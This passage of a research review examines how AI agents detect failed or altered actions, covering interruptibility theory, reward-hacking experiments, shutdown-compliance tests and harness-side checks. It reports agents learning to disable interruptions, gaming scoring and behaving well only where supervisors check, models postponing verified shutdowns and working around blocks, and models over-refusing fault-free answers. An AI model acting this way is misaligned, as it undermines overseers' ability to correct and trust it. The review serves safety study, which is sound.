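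Another approach uses a language model to simulate the environment, generating the result of each command the agent issues. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately seven models could do this. Each model received the current state, a tool call and the tool's program code, and had to predict both the tool's reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of cases on average. Accuracy fell sharply when something did change. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the whole state correctly in 22 per cent of cases with one or two changes, 8.5 per cent with three to six, and 4 per cent with seven or more.

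The model's replies were much more accurate than its states. With three to six changes, 76.5 per cent of its replies exactly matched the real tool's. So in at least 68 per cent of those cases (76.5 − 8.5), the agent would have received the correct reply while the simulated state was wrong. This is a silent fault on a write. Hardly any training method includes such faults on purpose, but a simulated environment could produce them constantly without anyone knowing. Exact matching may exaggerate the problem, because some tools record values, such as the current time, that the model may have been unable to predict. In actual training, however, a simulator often has to infer the current state from the conversation, which is harder than being given it.

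### What a broken task teaches

Suppose a fault in the environment makes every honest solution fail, and only an exploit passes. VeriGUI's training algorithm scores each attempt relative to its group, so if six honest attempts all earn zero, the model learns nothing from them and only computing time is wasted.

Suppose the model happens to find the exploit in one of the six attempts and scores 1. The average is 1/6 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the exploit gets +2.24 and each honest attempt gets −0.45. Training makes the exploit much more likely and the honest attempts less likely, including any that stopped and accurately reported the fault. The model may also learn that checking its work is pointless, since careful and careless honest attempts get the same score.

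Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that such lessons carry over to new tasks. They trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could exploit, and its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. They also trained versions that had first learned a set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. Those versions learned to exploit the coding tests too, even when part of the training still rewarded the principles. But on simple writing tasks quite unlike the training, they gamed the scoring less than the original model did.

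Even without training, seeing honest work fail can make agents slightly more likely to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agents cheated when the team record was empty, but 14 per cent did when it showed six teammates whose honest code had failed. None of those teammates had shown them how to cheat.

Some evidence suggests that training can also teach the opposite lesson. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, and Astra's attack rate on the planted-flag test was zero, even though OpenAI had not trained it on environments built to resemble that test. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways, so the penalties may not fully explain the result.

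Penalties only work on exploits that developers detect. Developers can also give agents in every training task a way to stop and report a problem, and have someone investigate reports that match no injected fault. If the fault is real, the agent earns the reward and the developers repair the task before agents can learn anything else from it.

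## Learning to avoid having one's actions changed

Some mismatches between the agent's command *c* and the executed action *a* are deliberate and legitimate. A safety filter may block a command to delete a database, or a person may stop a run halfway and give the agent something else to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent safely at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *Interruptibility* that an interruptible agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions" after it is interrupted.

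An agent that gets better at noticing failed commands will probably also get better at noticing interventions that change its actions. It might then learn to prevent them.

Interventions can distort what an agent learns even if the agent never resists them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

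### Issued and executed policies

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021) drop this assumption in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They start with a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. They then add a rule, *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process.

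The agent now has two policies. The virtual policy, π, describes the actions it issues, and the empirical policy, π̇(*a* | *s*) = *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), describes the actions that happen. They are identical if nothing interferes. Because the rule *P*_A can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who first tests what the agent would do in other states, as well as a simple filter or a damaged motor.

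Langlois and Everitt distinguish two reasons an agent might have to adapt. An agent with an adversarial state incentive gains by moving to states where modifications are weaker. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive gains by changing its policy so that the rule modifies its actions less. The objective that an agent's learning algorithm optimizes determines which of these incentives it has.

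### A route with an interruption

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. The direct route passes through a corridor where a supervisor stops the robot half the time. It gets nothing when stopped, so the direct route gives an average reward of 5. The robot can also disable the interruption first, which reduces the reward by 1 but guarantees a reward of 9.

*Reward maximisation* depends only on the total reward that a policy earns in practice. Since 9 is more than 5, the reward maximiser disables the interruption. It would do so whenever the supervisor stopped more than one run in ten, because 10 × (1 − *p*) is below 9 when *p* is above 0.1. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy satisfies this objective exactly when it is optimal for the process with the modifications included. The objective therefore allows both incentives.

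*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of executing action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *R* is the immediate reward and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. The equation assumes that the agent's best next action will be carried out. *P*_A doesn't appear in it, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications, which is the second proposition. In the example, the agent values the direct route at 10 and disabling the interruption at 9. It takes the direct route every time and earns 5 on average.

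This works because Q-learning lowers its estimate for "stay" when the supervisor replaces "forward" with "stay". Its estimate for "forward" remains 10, because the robot reached the goal every time it actually went forward.

The *policy value* objectives replace the maximum with the value of the next action under the agent's own policy:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The agent then chooses the action with the highest *Q*. Here *a*′ could be the action the agent would issue or the one that is executed. If it is the issued action, the agent ignores modifications, as under Bellman optimality (the third proposition). If it is the executed action, *Q* is the true value of the empirical policy (the fourth proposition), and the agent allows for modifications in later steps but not in the current one. It can therefore have the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

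| Objective | Value of the direct route | Value of disabling first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 5 | 9 | Disable |
| Bellman optimality | 10 | 9 | Direct route |
| Virtual policy value | 10 | 9 | Direct route |
| Empirical policy value | 5 | 9 | Disable |

The empirical objective doesn't always have a solution. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a modification takes effect only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best unless the agent is certain to choose it, so no policy is stable.

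They also prove that Q-learning and a "virtual" version of the algorithm Sarsa converge to the policies that ignore modifications, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. A supervisor who always blocks an action breaks this condition, since the agent never learns what the action would have done. Orseau and Armstrong, who earlier proved a similar result for interruptions, satisfy the condition by letting some interruptions fail, less often as training goes on.

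### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. Doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks whether it would exploit the flaw in simulation and, if so, aborts the run with a penalty of 3.

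Four algorithms were trained to convergence, including an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn more reward. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
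| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

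They also used two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, which is similar to the route example, an agent may be stopped in a corridor unless it first steps on a button that disables the interruption. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not, although individual runs of virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between the two strategies.

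### The price of ignoring changes

In the other environment, the agent passes a bottle of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Here the results were reversed. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it.

An agent trained with an objective that ignores modifications doesn't resist its supervisor, but it also doesn't notice damage to itself. These algorithms don't distinguish between a supervisor replacing an action and a broken motor changing it.

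Developers can partly avoid this by recording the executed action in the training data, because Q-learning then ignores the change. If the data contain the issued action instead, Q-learning treats the change as part of how the world works and adapts to it. In the route example, a log that recorded "forward" for the stopped runs too would lower the value of "forward" from 10 to 5, and the agent would learn to disable the interruption. Leike and colleagues' Q-learning agent, Rainbow, was indifferent to interruptions only after they changed the code so that it learned from the action taken rather than the one it had proposed.

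So developers could log the executed action for legitimate interventions and the issued action for damage. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, not on what it would do in other states. The harness would also have to identify which changes are legitimate. That is easy for changes made by its own safety filter, but hard for silent faults and harder still for hostile changes, which may be disguised.

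### Noticing during a task and adapting during training

The agents in these experiments didn't need to notice the interventions to adapt to them. The evolution strategy learned to pass the supervisor's check using only the total reward of each policy it tried. This adaptation happens across many training runs, as the algorithm keeps whatever got more reward, so hiding interventions from an agent would not prevent it.

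Within a single task, an agent may notice that its command was blocked, understand why, and carry on without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A language model can also change its plan without having been trained on interventions, because it can reason about them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often looked for another way to finish a task after being blocked.

Noticing interventions and learning to avoid them can reinforce each other. An agent that recognises an intervention can try different responses to it, and training can then favour whichever response earns the most reward. This is the more plausible way for vigilance to make an agent harder to correct.

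### Does vigilance undermine correction?

The worry has three premises:

1. Vigilance reveals interventions that the agent would otherwise have missed.
2. Knowing about interventions changes how the agent behaves.
3. Reward favours the changes that help it evade interventions.

A filter that blocks a command usually returns an error message, and agents already notice most of those, so vigilance would mainly reveal silent interventions. Models are unreliable at recognising these, such as when a supervisor replaces a command without saying so or edits the agent's earlier turns. But supervision that depends on going unnoticed would be fragile anyway, since developers want agents to get better at noticing silent faults.

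Evidence on whether knowing about an intervention changes a model's behaviour is mixed, and much of it concerns a different kind of intervention called activation steering, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activations to change its output. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report such patterns. The best detected 95.5 per cent of them, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs. But steering five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions worked more often than steering the original models, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Part of the reason is probably that fine-tuning made the models less robust in general, and nothing in their training rewarded resistance.

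In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered a question. In 3.8 per cent of responses, the model stopped, started again and gave a better answer. Telling it to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised this to 14.8 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish harmful steering from steering meant to make it safer. So a general instruction to monitor itself could also make a model resist legitimate correction. However, their control experiments suggest that the model mostly starts again because of the off-topic text it has already written, rather than because it detects the steering.

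The claim that reward favours evasion has the strongest theoretical support. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a whole class of problems. In these problems, the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward, and the reward wrongly gives some catastrophic states a positive value. Because the result is about the class as a whole, it doesn't show that evasion earns more reward in every environment.

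Often the easiest way for an agent to avoid interventions is to stop needing them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies agents that learn from an expert's interventions, and measures how often the expert still has to intervene. This rate can fall because the agent has stopped making mistakes, which is good, or because it has found a way to prevent the expert from intervening, which is bad. The rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

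Developers can also change the reward. In the route example, a penalty of more than 4 for disabling the interruption makes the direct route better. If developers detect only one attempt in five, the penalty has to exceed 20. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal of a basic kind can be rebuilt so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The proof concerns optimal policies, which a trained language model may not follow.

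The worry is reasonable if developers train for vigilance and reward only finished tasks, but none of the premises is strong enough to show that vigilance is a bad idea. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had penalised for unauthorised actions during training, tried to get past blocks much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differ in other ways, but this suggests that a model can notice blocks more often without trying more often to get past them.

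### Which objective resembles language model training

Developers mostly train language model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make the commands in high-reward runs more likely. The basic update follows

E[*R* Σ ∇ log π(*c* | *h*)],

where *R* is now the total reward for a run, the sum is over its steps, and ∇ log π(*c* | *h*) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of issuing command *c* after history *h*. If a supervisor changes a command after the model has written it, the formula still credits the command the model issued, but *R* reflects what happened afterwards.

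This suggests that such training resembles reward maximisation more than Bellman optimality, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding about language models. In the route example, suppose the model disables the interruption in a share *p* of its runs. Its average reward is then 5 + 4*p*. A run in which it disables the interruption receives a reward of 9, which is 4(1 − *p*) above average, so training makes disabling more likely until the model always does it.

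Leike and colleagues provide some evidence that agents can learn to avoid having their actions changed. Their policy-gradient agent, A2C, learned to press a button that disabled the interruption. But the agent was a small network that moved around a grid, not a language model.

The resemblance is also incomplete. The formula is exact only if the supervisor's rule doesn't depend on the model's weights. If the supervisor inspects the model's activations or tests it elsewhere, the basic update misses part of how a change in the weights would affect the reward. Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in an environment that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved differently from all their other algorithms and earned an average of −0.54, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They left explaining its behaviour precisely to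 future work, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of this kind can easily be made safe to interrupt.

In practice, a model can only learn from behaviour it tries. If it never disables an interruption during training, or if nobody interrupts it, the reward does not directly train it to disable interruptions.

### Announcing legitimate interventions

Supervisors could tell an agent when they change its actions, so that it doesn't have to work out whether the cause was a fault, an attack or a person. The agent could then continue from the right state instead of retrying a blocked command.

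In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose control policy keeps a memory of past observations. When a pilot or safety system takes over, this memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, and collisions become more likely after the policy regains control. Giving the policy information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74 per cent in the best design, without worsening uninterrupted flights.

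An announcement also has to be credible, since anyone who can write to an agent's inputs could forge one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded tasks and tested how seven models responded. The models could check the request's digital signature in some tests but had no way to verify it in others. The table shows results for command-line tasks and how often each model obeyed a false request planted in a file or query result when it had no way to verify the request.

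| Model | Didn't stop, no check | Didn't stop, check available | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

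Without a way to check whether a request was genuine, Qwen and Fable 5 resisted false requests best but also ignored many real ones. Adding a check mostly fixed this for Fable 5, but some models continued even after confirming that a request was genuine. In recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8 per cent of the failures to stop came after a successful check. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

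Announcing interruptions doesn't remove the conflict during training either, because the rewards stay the same. A robot that knows when and why the supervisor will stop it still gets a reward of 5 on the direct route and 9 if it disables the interruption. Advance notice might even make evasion easier to learn. Orseau and Armstrong treat scheduled interruptions as a separate problem, since the agent should prepare for them but not resist them, and suggest they may need a completely different solution.

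Developers could instead compensate the agent for legitimate interruptions. If a stopped run also earned 10, the direct route would always be worth 10, and the robot would gain nothing by disabling the interruption. But if a stopped run earned 12, the average would rise to 11, and the robot would have a reason to get itself stopped. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of the training data, a seemingly simpler option, can also bias what the agent learns. If the supervisor stops the robot only when it is about to hit someone, the remaining runs make the route look safe. Compensation has the same problem, because it rewards the robot as if the run had gone well. The supervisor's reason for stopping a run therefore needs to affect the reward too, so that the robot learns to avoid collisions but not the supervisor.

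## Checks outside the model

A developer can have the harness check for mismatches instead of training the model to notice them. This avoids the risk that training will also teach the model to game a reward or avoid its supervisors. The harness runs the same check however confident the model is, and improving the harness helps every model that uses it. It may also have information the model lacks, as in the GitLab tests, where that information showed that no verification had run. But the harness will miss anything that no one thought to have it check.

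### True, false and unknown

Developers can write an effect check as a condition *C*(*s*′) on the state after a command. For *mkdir*, the condition is that a folder with the right name exists in the right place. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives a stricter condition for recording an invoice. The row must exist and contain the right invoice number and amount, because a check for the row alone would accept a half-finished write.

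The check can return true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because changes take time to appear. In a simulated mail service built by Li, search results for sent mail lag by 120 seconds. Suppose an agent sends a message, gets a timeout, and searches 30 seconds later. If the message is there, the check returns true. If it isn't, either the message was never sent or the search hasn't caught up, so the check returns unknown. It returns false only if the message is still missing after the longest time the request could spend in transit plus the 120-second lag.

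An agent that treats an unknown outcome as a failure will send things twice. Li studied cases where a write had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, and the agent checked before resending. Agents created duplicates in 13.4 per cent of these cases when the check returned out-of-date information, and in 0.8 per cent when the information was current.

A misleading check can be worse than none. Across several kinds of fault, frontier models duplicated 28 to 31 per cent of ordinary writes that they could check, but only 13 per cent of those they couldn't check. Without a check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

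*AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests this situation with pairs of hidden worlds. An agent books a train journey and the tool replies that the booking is pending. In one world the booking has gone through, and an agent that books again ends up with two tickets. In the other it hasn't, and an agent that does nothing more has no ticket. Only an agent that checks first does well in both.

### A payment that times out

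Suppose an agent charges a customer $50 for an invoice. The payment service charges the card, but its response gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. If the agent resends the request, the customer pays $100.

Mansoor and colleagues propose verify-before-retry, in which the harness looks for a charge with the right invoice number and amount before resending a request. If it finds the charge, it reports success. If there is no such charge, it resends the request. If it can't tell, it waits and tries again. When the attempts run out, the algorithm returns a failure, which would be wrong if the payment had gone through. Returning "unknown" would be safer.

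The payment is only an illustration. Their experiments used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent and gave it two other tasks: activating a customer's account with one welcome message, and recording an invoice. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35 per cent, and delayed readings, partial writes and conflicts also occurred. The table shows the share of runs with duplicate actions.

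| Fault level | Message task, blind retry | Message task, check first | Invoice task, blind retry | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault level, success on the message task also rose from 64 to 100 per cent. A fifth of the same runs had duplicate actions, so the success measure evidently doesn't rule them out.

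The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the blind-retry agent was instructed to retry without checking. Frontier models in Li's tests, which were instructed to do everything exactly once, almost always checked on their own after a lost confirmation, so the harness would help them much less.

In a separate test at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions of the message task. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58 per cent of runs, checking before a retry in 72 per cent, and checking without retrying in 80 per cent. The last two figures are too close for me to conclude that retrying is harmful, but most of the benefit clearly came from the check.

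A more serious gap is that the algorithm runs its check only after an ambiguous response, not after a reported success. It would therefore miss a write that the tool reports as done and then discards. In principle, the harness can easily close this gap by running the same check after a reported success, at least for steps that matter.

### When checking is not enough

Li's proof showed that no check can determine whether a request will take effect while it is still in transit. Li also measured how much waiting helps a harness. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that checked immediately got the right number of effects in 38 per cent of runs, about the same as with no harness check. Waiting 120 seconds before checking raised this to 99 per cent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness with an assumed delay limit of one hour got the right number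 in only 84 per cent of runs, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average.

Idempotency keys, which let a service recognise and ignore a repeated request, work better. With the same widely varying delays, but with every write accepting a key, agents produced the right number of effects in 92 per cent of runs, and runs took about a minute. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The failures came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, so the harness should probably set the key.

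A harness can also make things worse. Many programs automatically resend failed requests, and when Li added this feature, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72 to 50 per cent.

Sometimes an agent checks before the outcome of an action has been determined. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates merchants who have to decide whether to ship goods while a card payment is still being processed. In one case, the merchant submits a payment at 10 seconds and an agent takes over at 120 seconds. The payment goes through at 300 seconds, but the notification to the merchant's systems gets lost. An authoritative check returns "unknown" until 300 seconds and "settled" afterwards. The goods have to ship by 600 seconds, so an agent that waits and checks again can still ship them on time.

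A hand-written program did nothing irreversible until the check gave a final answer, and it handled 85.4 per cent of runs exactly right. It failed every run in which the answer arrived after the shipping deadline, and these runs accounted for most of its losses. On a smaller set of 86 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the program both scored 93.0 per cent, but Gemini's mistakes cost about twice as much. The models Sharma evaluated used the authoritative check in 99.6 per cent of runs without being told to prefer it. If a tool offers a check that returns "unknown" when it has no final answer, current models may not need a harness to make them use it.

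### Rules learned from normal runs

An effect check requires someone to write down what each command should do. The monitor in *Outcome Monitors* instead learns its rules from clean runs. It keeps a rule, such as that the flight number in a reply must match the one in the request, only if those runs contain enough examples and no exceptions. Learning the rules takes less than two seconds and no model calls.

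When a new result breaks a rule, the harness passes it to the agent with a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that could do the same step, including the one that just failed. The agent can ignore the note.

On 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9 per cent of runs without the notes and 28.1 per cent with them. The improvement was significant for each model, but 230 of the 320 runs with notes still failed. After a note, agents switched to one of the listed alternatives 48.6 per cent of the time and retried the same tool 14.0 per cent of the time.

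A further experiment tested which part of the note helped. Two DeepSeek models each worked on 57 new tasks. They completed 25 per cent of runs with no notes, 26 per cent with a general warning that the result might be unreliable, and 38 per cent when the warning came with the list of tools. The gain in this experiment therefore came from the list. Agents seem to have needed help finding another route at least as much as they needed help noticing the fault.

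However, the warnings in this experiment appeared on every tool result, whether or not it was suspect. The agent couldn't use them to identify which result was wrong, so it is unsurprising that they had no effect on their own. The experiment doesn't rule out that a warning shown only on suspect results could help without the list. In another comparison, naming the broken rule did no better than a general warning in the same place, but both versions included the list, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

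The notes helped most when a fault would otherwise have blocked the task. In a simulated shop, when an order had an impossible status, agents completed 20 of 50 tasks with the notes and 6 without them. When the payment total didn't match the items, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the notes.

Learned rules also detect a fault only when it looks like a violation of earlier patterns, which is why detection fell to about 46 per cent on the faults based on real incidents. The notes did not change how many of those tasks agents completed. The monitor missed all 16 cases of one type of fault involving truncation.

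### Exact checks

The system built by Dip and colleagues, called SilentGuard, uses relationships that must hold for any correct database. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. For two conditions *A* (tumour) and *B* (passed), let *N* be the number of records the database reports. Then

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

A working database returns 90, 30 and 120, and 90 + 30 = 120. If the database silently ignores *B*, it returns 120 all three times. Since 120 + 120 isn't 120, the harness can detect the error without having the right answer.

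The harness has to test each condition in turn. Suppose the database ignores *A* instead, and 250 of its 400 records passed quality control. The three queries then return 250, 150 and 400, which add up. But if the harness swaps the roles of *A* and *B*, all three queries return 250, and the fault shows because the first two results don't add up to the third. A request with *k* conditions needs up to 2*k* extra queries.

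If a result fails the check twice, SilentGuard removes the number before the agent sees it. The agent may then report only a count that has passed the check, or say that the count can't be determined. After rejecting two unchecked counts, the harness itself reports that the count can't be determined. The table shows how this worked in different settings. The results for new faults come from running the harness without a model.

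| Setting | Outcome | No check | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults it was designed for | Wrong | 74.0% | 1.7% |
| | Correct | 16.4% | 2.4% |
| New kinds of fault | Wrong | 61.1% | 24.5% |
| | Correct | 38.9% | 19.0% |
| Real APIs, slightly wrong documentation | Wrong | 89.8% | 21.3% |
| | Correct | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| No fault | Correct | 84.9% | 84.9% |

For the first row of faults, SilentGuard mostly replaces a wrong answer with no answer, which is usually preferable. If a quarter of requests hit such a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67 per cent of tasks and get 3.3 per cent of those answers wrong, compared with 90 per cent and 24.6 per cent without it.

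The result for real APIs is more useful because agents recovered from the faults. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research APIs silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large. For these mistakes, a much simpler check did as well as the full system. The harness compared the filter's name with the API's published list and rejected the request if the name wasn't there. Agents are good at noticing error messages, so they could then correct the name.

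The strongest evidence for leaving this decision to the harness comes from tests of three GPT-5.6 models. When told to run the count check themselves, the models gave wrong answers in 4.5 per cent of faulty runs, but their accuracy in fault-free runs fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent, apparently because they often declined to answer even when nothing was wrong. When the harness ran the check and withheld counts that failed, wrong answers fell to 0.5 per cent of faulty runs, and accuracy in fault-free runs was 98.1 per cent.

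Checking that counts add up exactly still depends on some assumptions. The sums may not match if a record has no quality-control status, because a database may count it as neither passed nor not passed, or if a count changes between queries. Wrong answers can also pass the check if they are consistent. For example, if a database counts everything beginning with "tumour", including a category such as "tumour-adjacent", the totals still add up. Deliberately false answers from an API can pass too, and an attacker who controls the only channel would make them consistent.

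### Checking the final answer

The Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built for their experiments with faulty tools waits until an error appears. From then on, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and may give the agent advice. When the agent submits its answer, it goes through a series of checks:

- *Recalculation.* If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
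- *Source.* Code rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, unless the recalculation supports it.
- *Restatement.* If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again.
- *Relevance.* For the remaining cases, the second model judges only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. An early version did badly because it only asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated, and the model had no way to verify the facts. Of that model's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

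The full version reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent of faulty runs and raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. Some of that improvement may have come from the advice, since the second model was stronger than any of the agents. The results varied between agents, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points but correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

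The Monitor helped least when data was truncated, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, because no error appeared. Its final checks would also have accepted the total from the agent that added up only half the revenue rows, since the sum was correct for the rows the agent had.

### Checks compared with training

A harness can check only what someone has specified or what it has learned from earlier runs. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in 13 well-documented public APIs and found that 61 allowed an exact check. They counted none of the five write operations among the 61 because they excluded the obvious check, reading the value back. A trained model could in principle notice a problem that nobody anticipated, such as when a colleague's email mentions that a file never arrived. But training methods so far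 use a narrow range of faults, and hardly any include discarded writes.

SilentGuard needed no extra model calls, but it roughly doubled the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the number of tokens. The Monitor made 6.4 calls to its stronger model per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. Training requires more resources at the start, and a trained agent that checks its own work still has longer runs because of those checks. An advantage of the harness is that developers can limit resource-intensive checks to payments and deletions.

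Exact checks can raise very few false alarms. SilentGuard's count check raised none on 36 tasks with no fault. Learned rules are less reliable, so when one fails, both *Outcome Monitors* and SilentGuard only warn the agent. Even warnings can do harm. In 114 pairs of runs with no fault, the warnings were followed by five extra successes and five extra failures. Studies of trained agents rarely report on false alarms, so it is hard to say whether training leads to fewer of them.

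Both approaches look weak on new kinds of fault. Detection by learned rules dropped by almost half on unfamiliar faults, and SilentGuard's rate of wrong answers was about 14 times as high as on the faults it was designed for. Near-perfect results on the faults a system was designed for therefore deserve some scepticism. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), for instance, reports that adding a verifier cut silent failures from between 13.2 and 17.6 per cent to zero, but only on a fixed set of fault templates. The evidence that trained agents generalise to new faults is even weaker.

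In one small experiment that combined the two approaches, Dip and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse to give a count when the harness warned of a failed check. Training used only one fault, in which the database dropped the last condition. Wrong answers fell from 100 to 0 per cent on that fault and from 73.3 to 6.7 per cent on five others. Accuracy with no fault rose from 86.7 to 100 per cent. But the model had learned to act on the warning rather than to find faults by itself. It refused on unfamiliar faults only when it could see the result of the harness's check, and it was wrong every time when the API returned consistently false data.

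Training the same model to repair the count instead worked less well. It made no mistakes on the fault it had trained on, but answered wrongly in 45.3 per cent of cases on the other five. When its output was more random, it answered wrongly in 90.0 per cent of cases on two of those five faults, up from 72.8 per cent before training.

The experiment covered only counts, and the harness only warned the model, so the results don't show how much training would help when the harness withholds the number. It may help little there, since untrained models already did well when the number was withheld. Training seems more likely to help where a check is too uncertain to justify withholding anything and the agent has to decide how seriously to take a warning.
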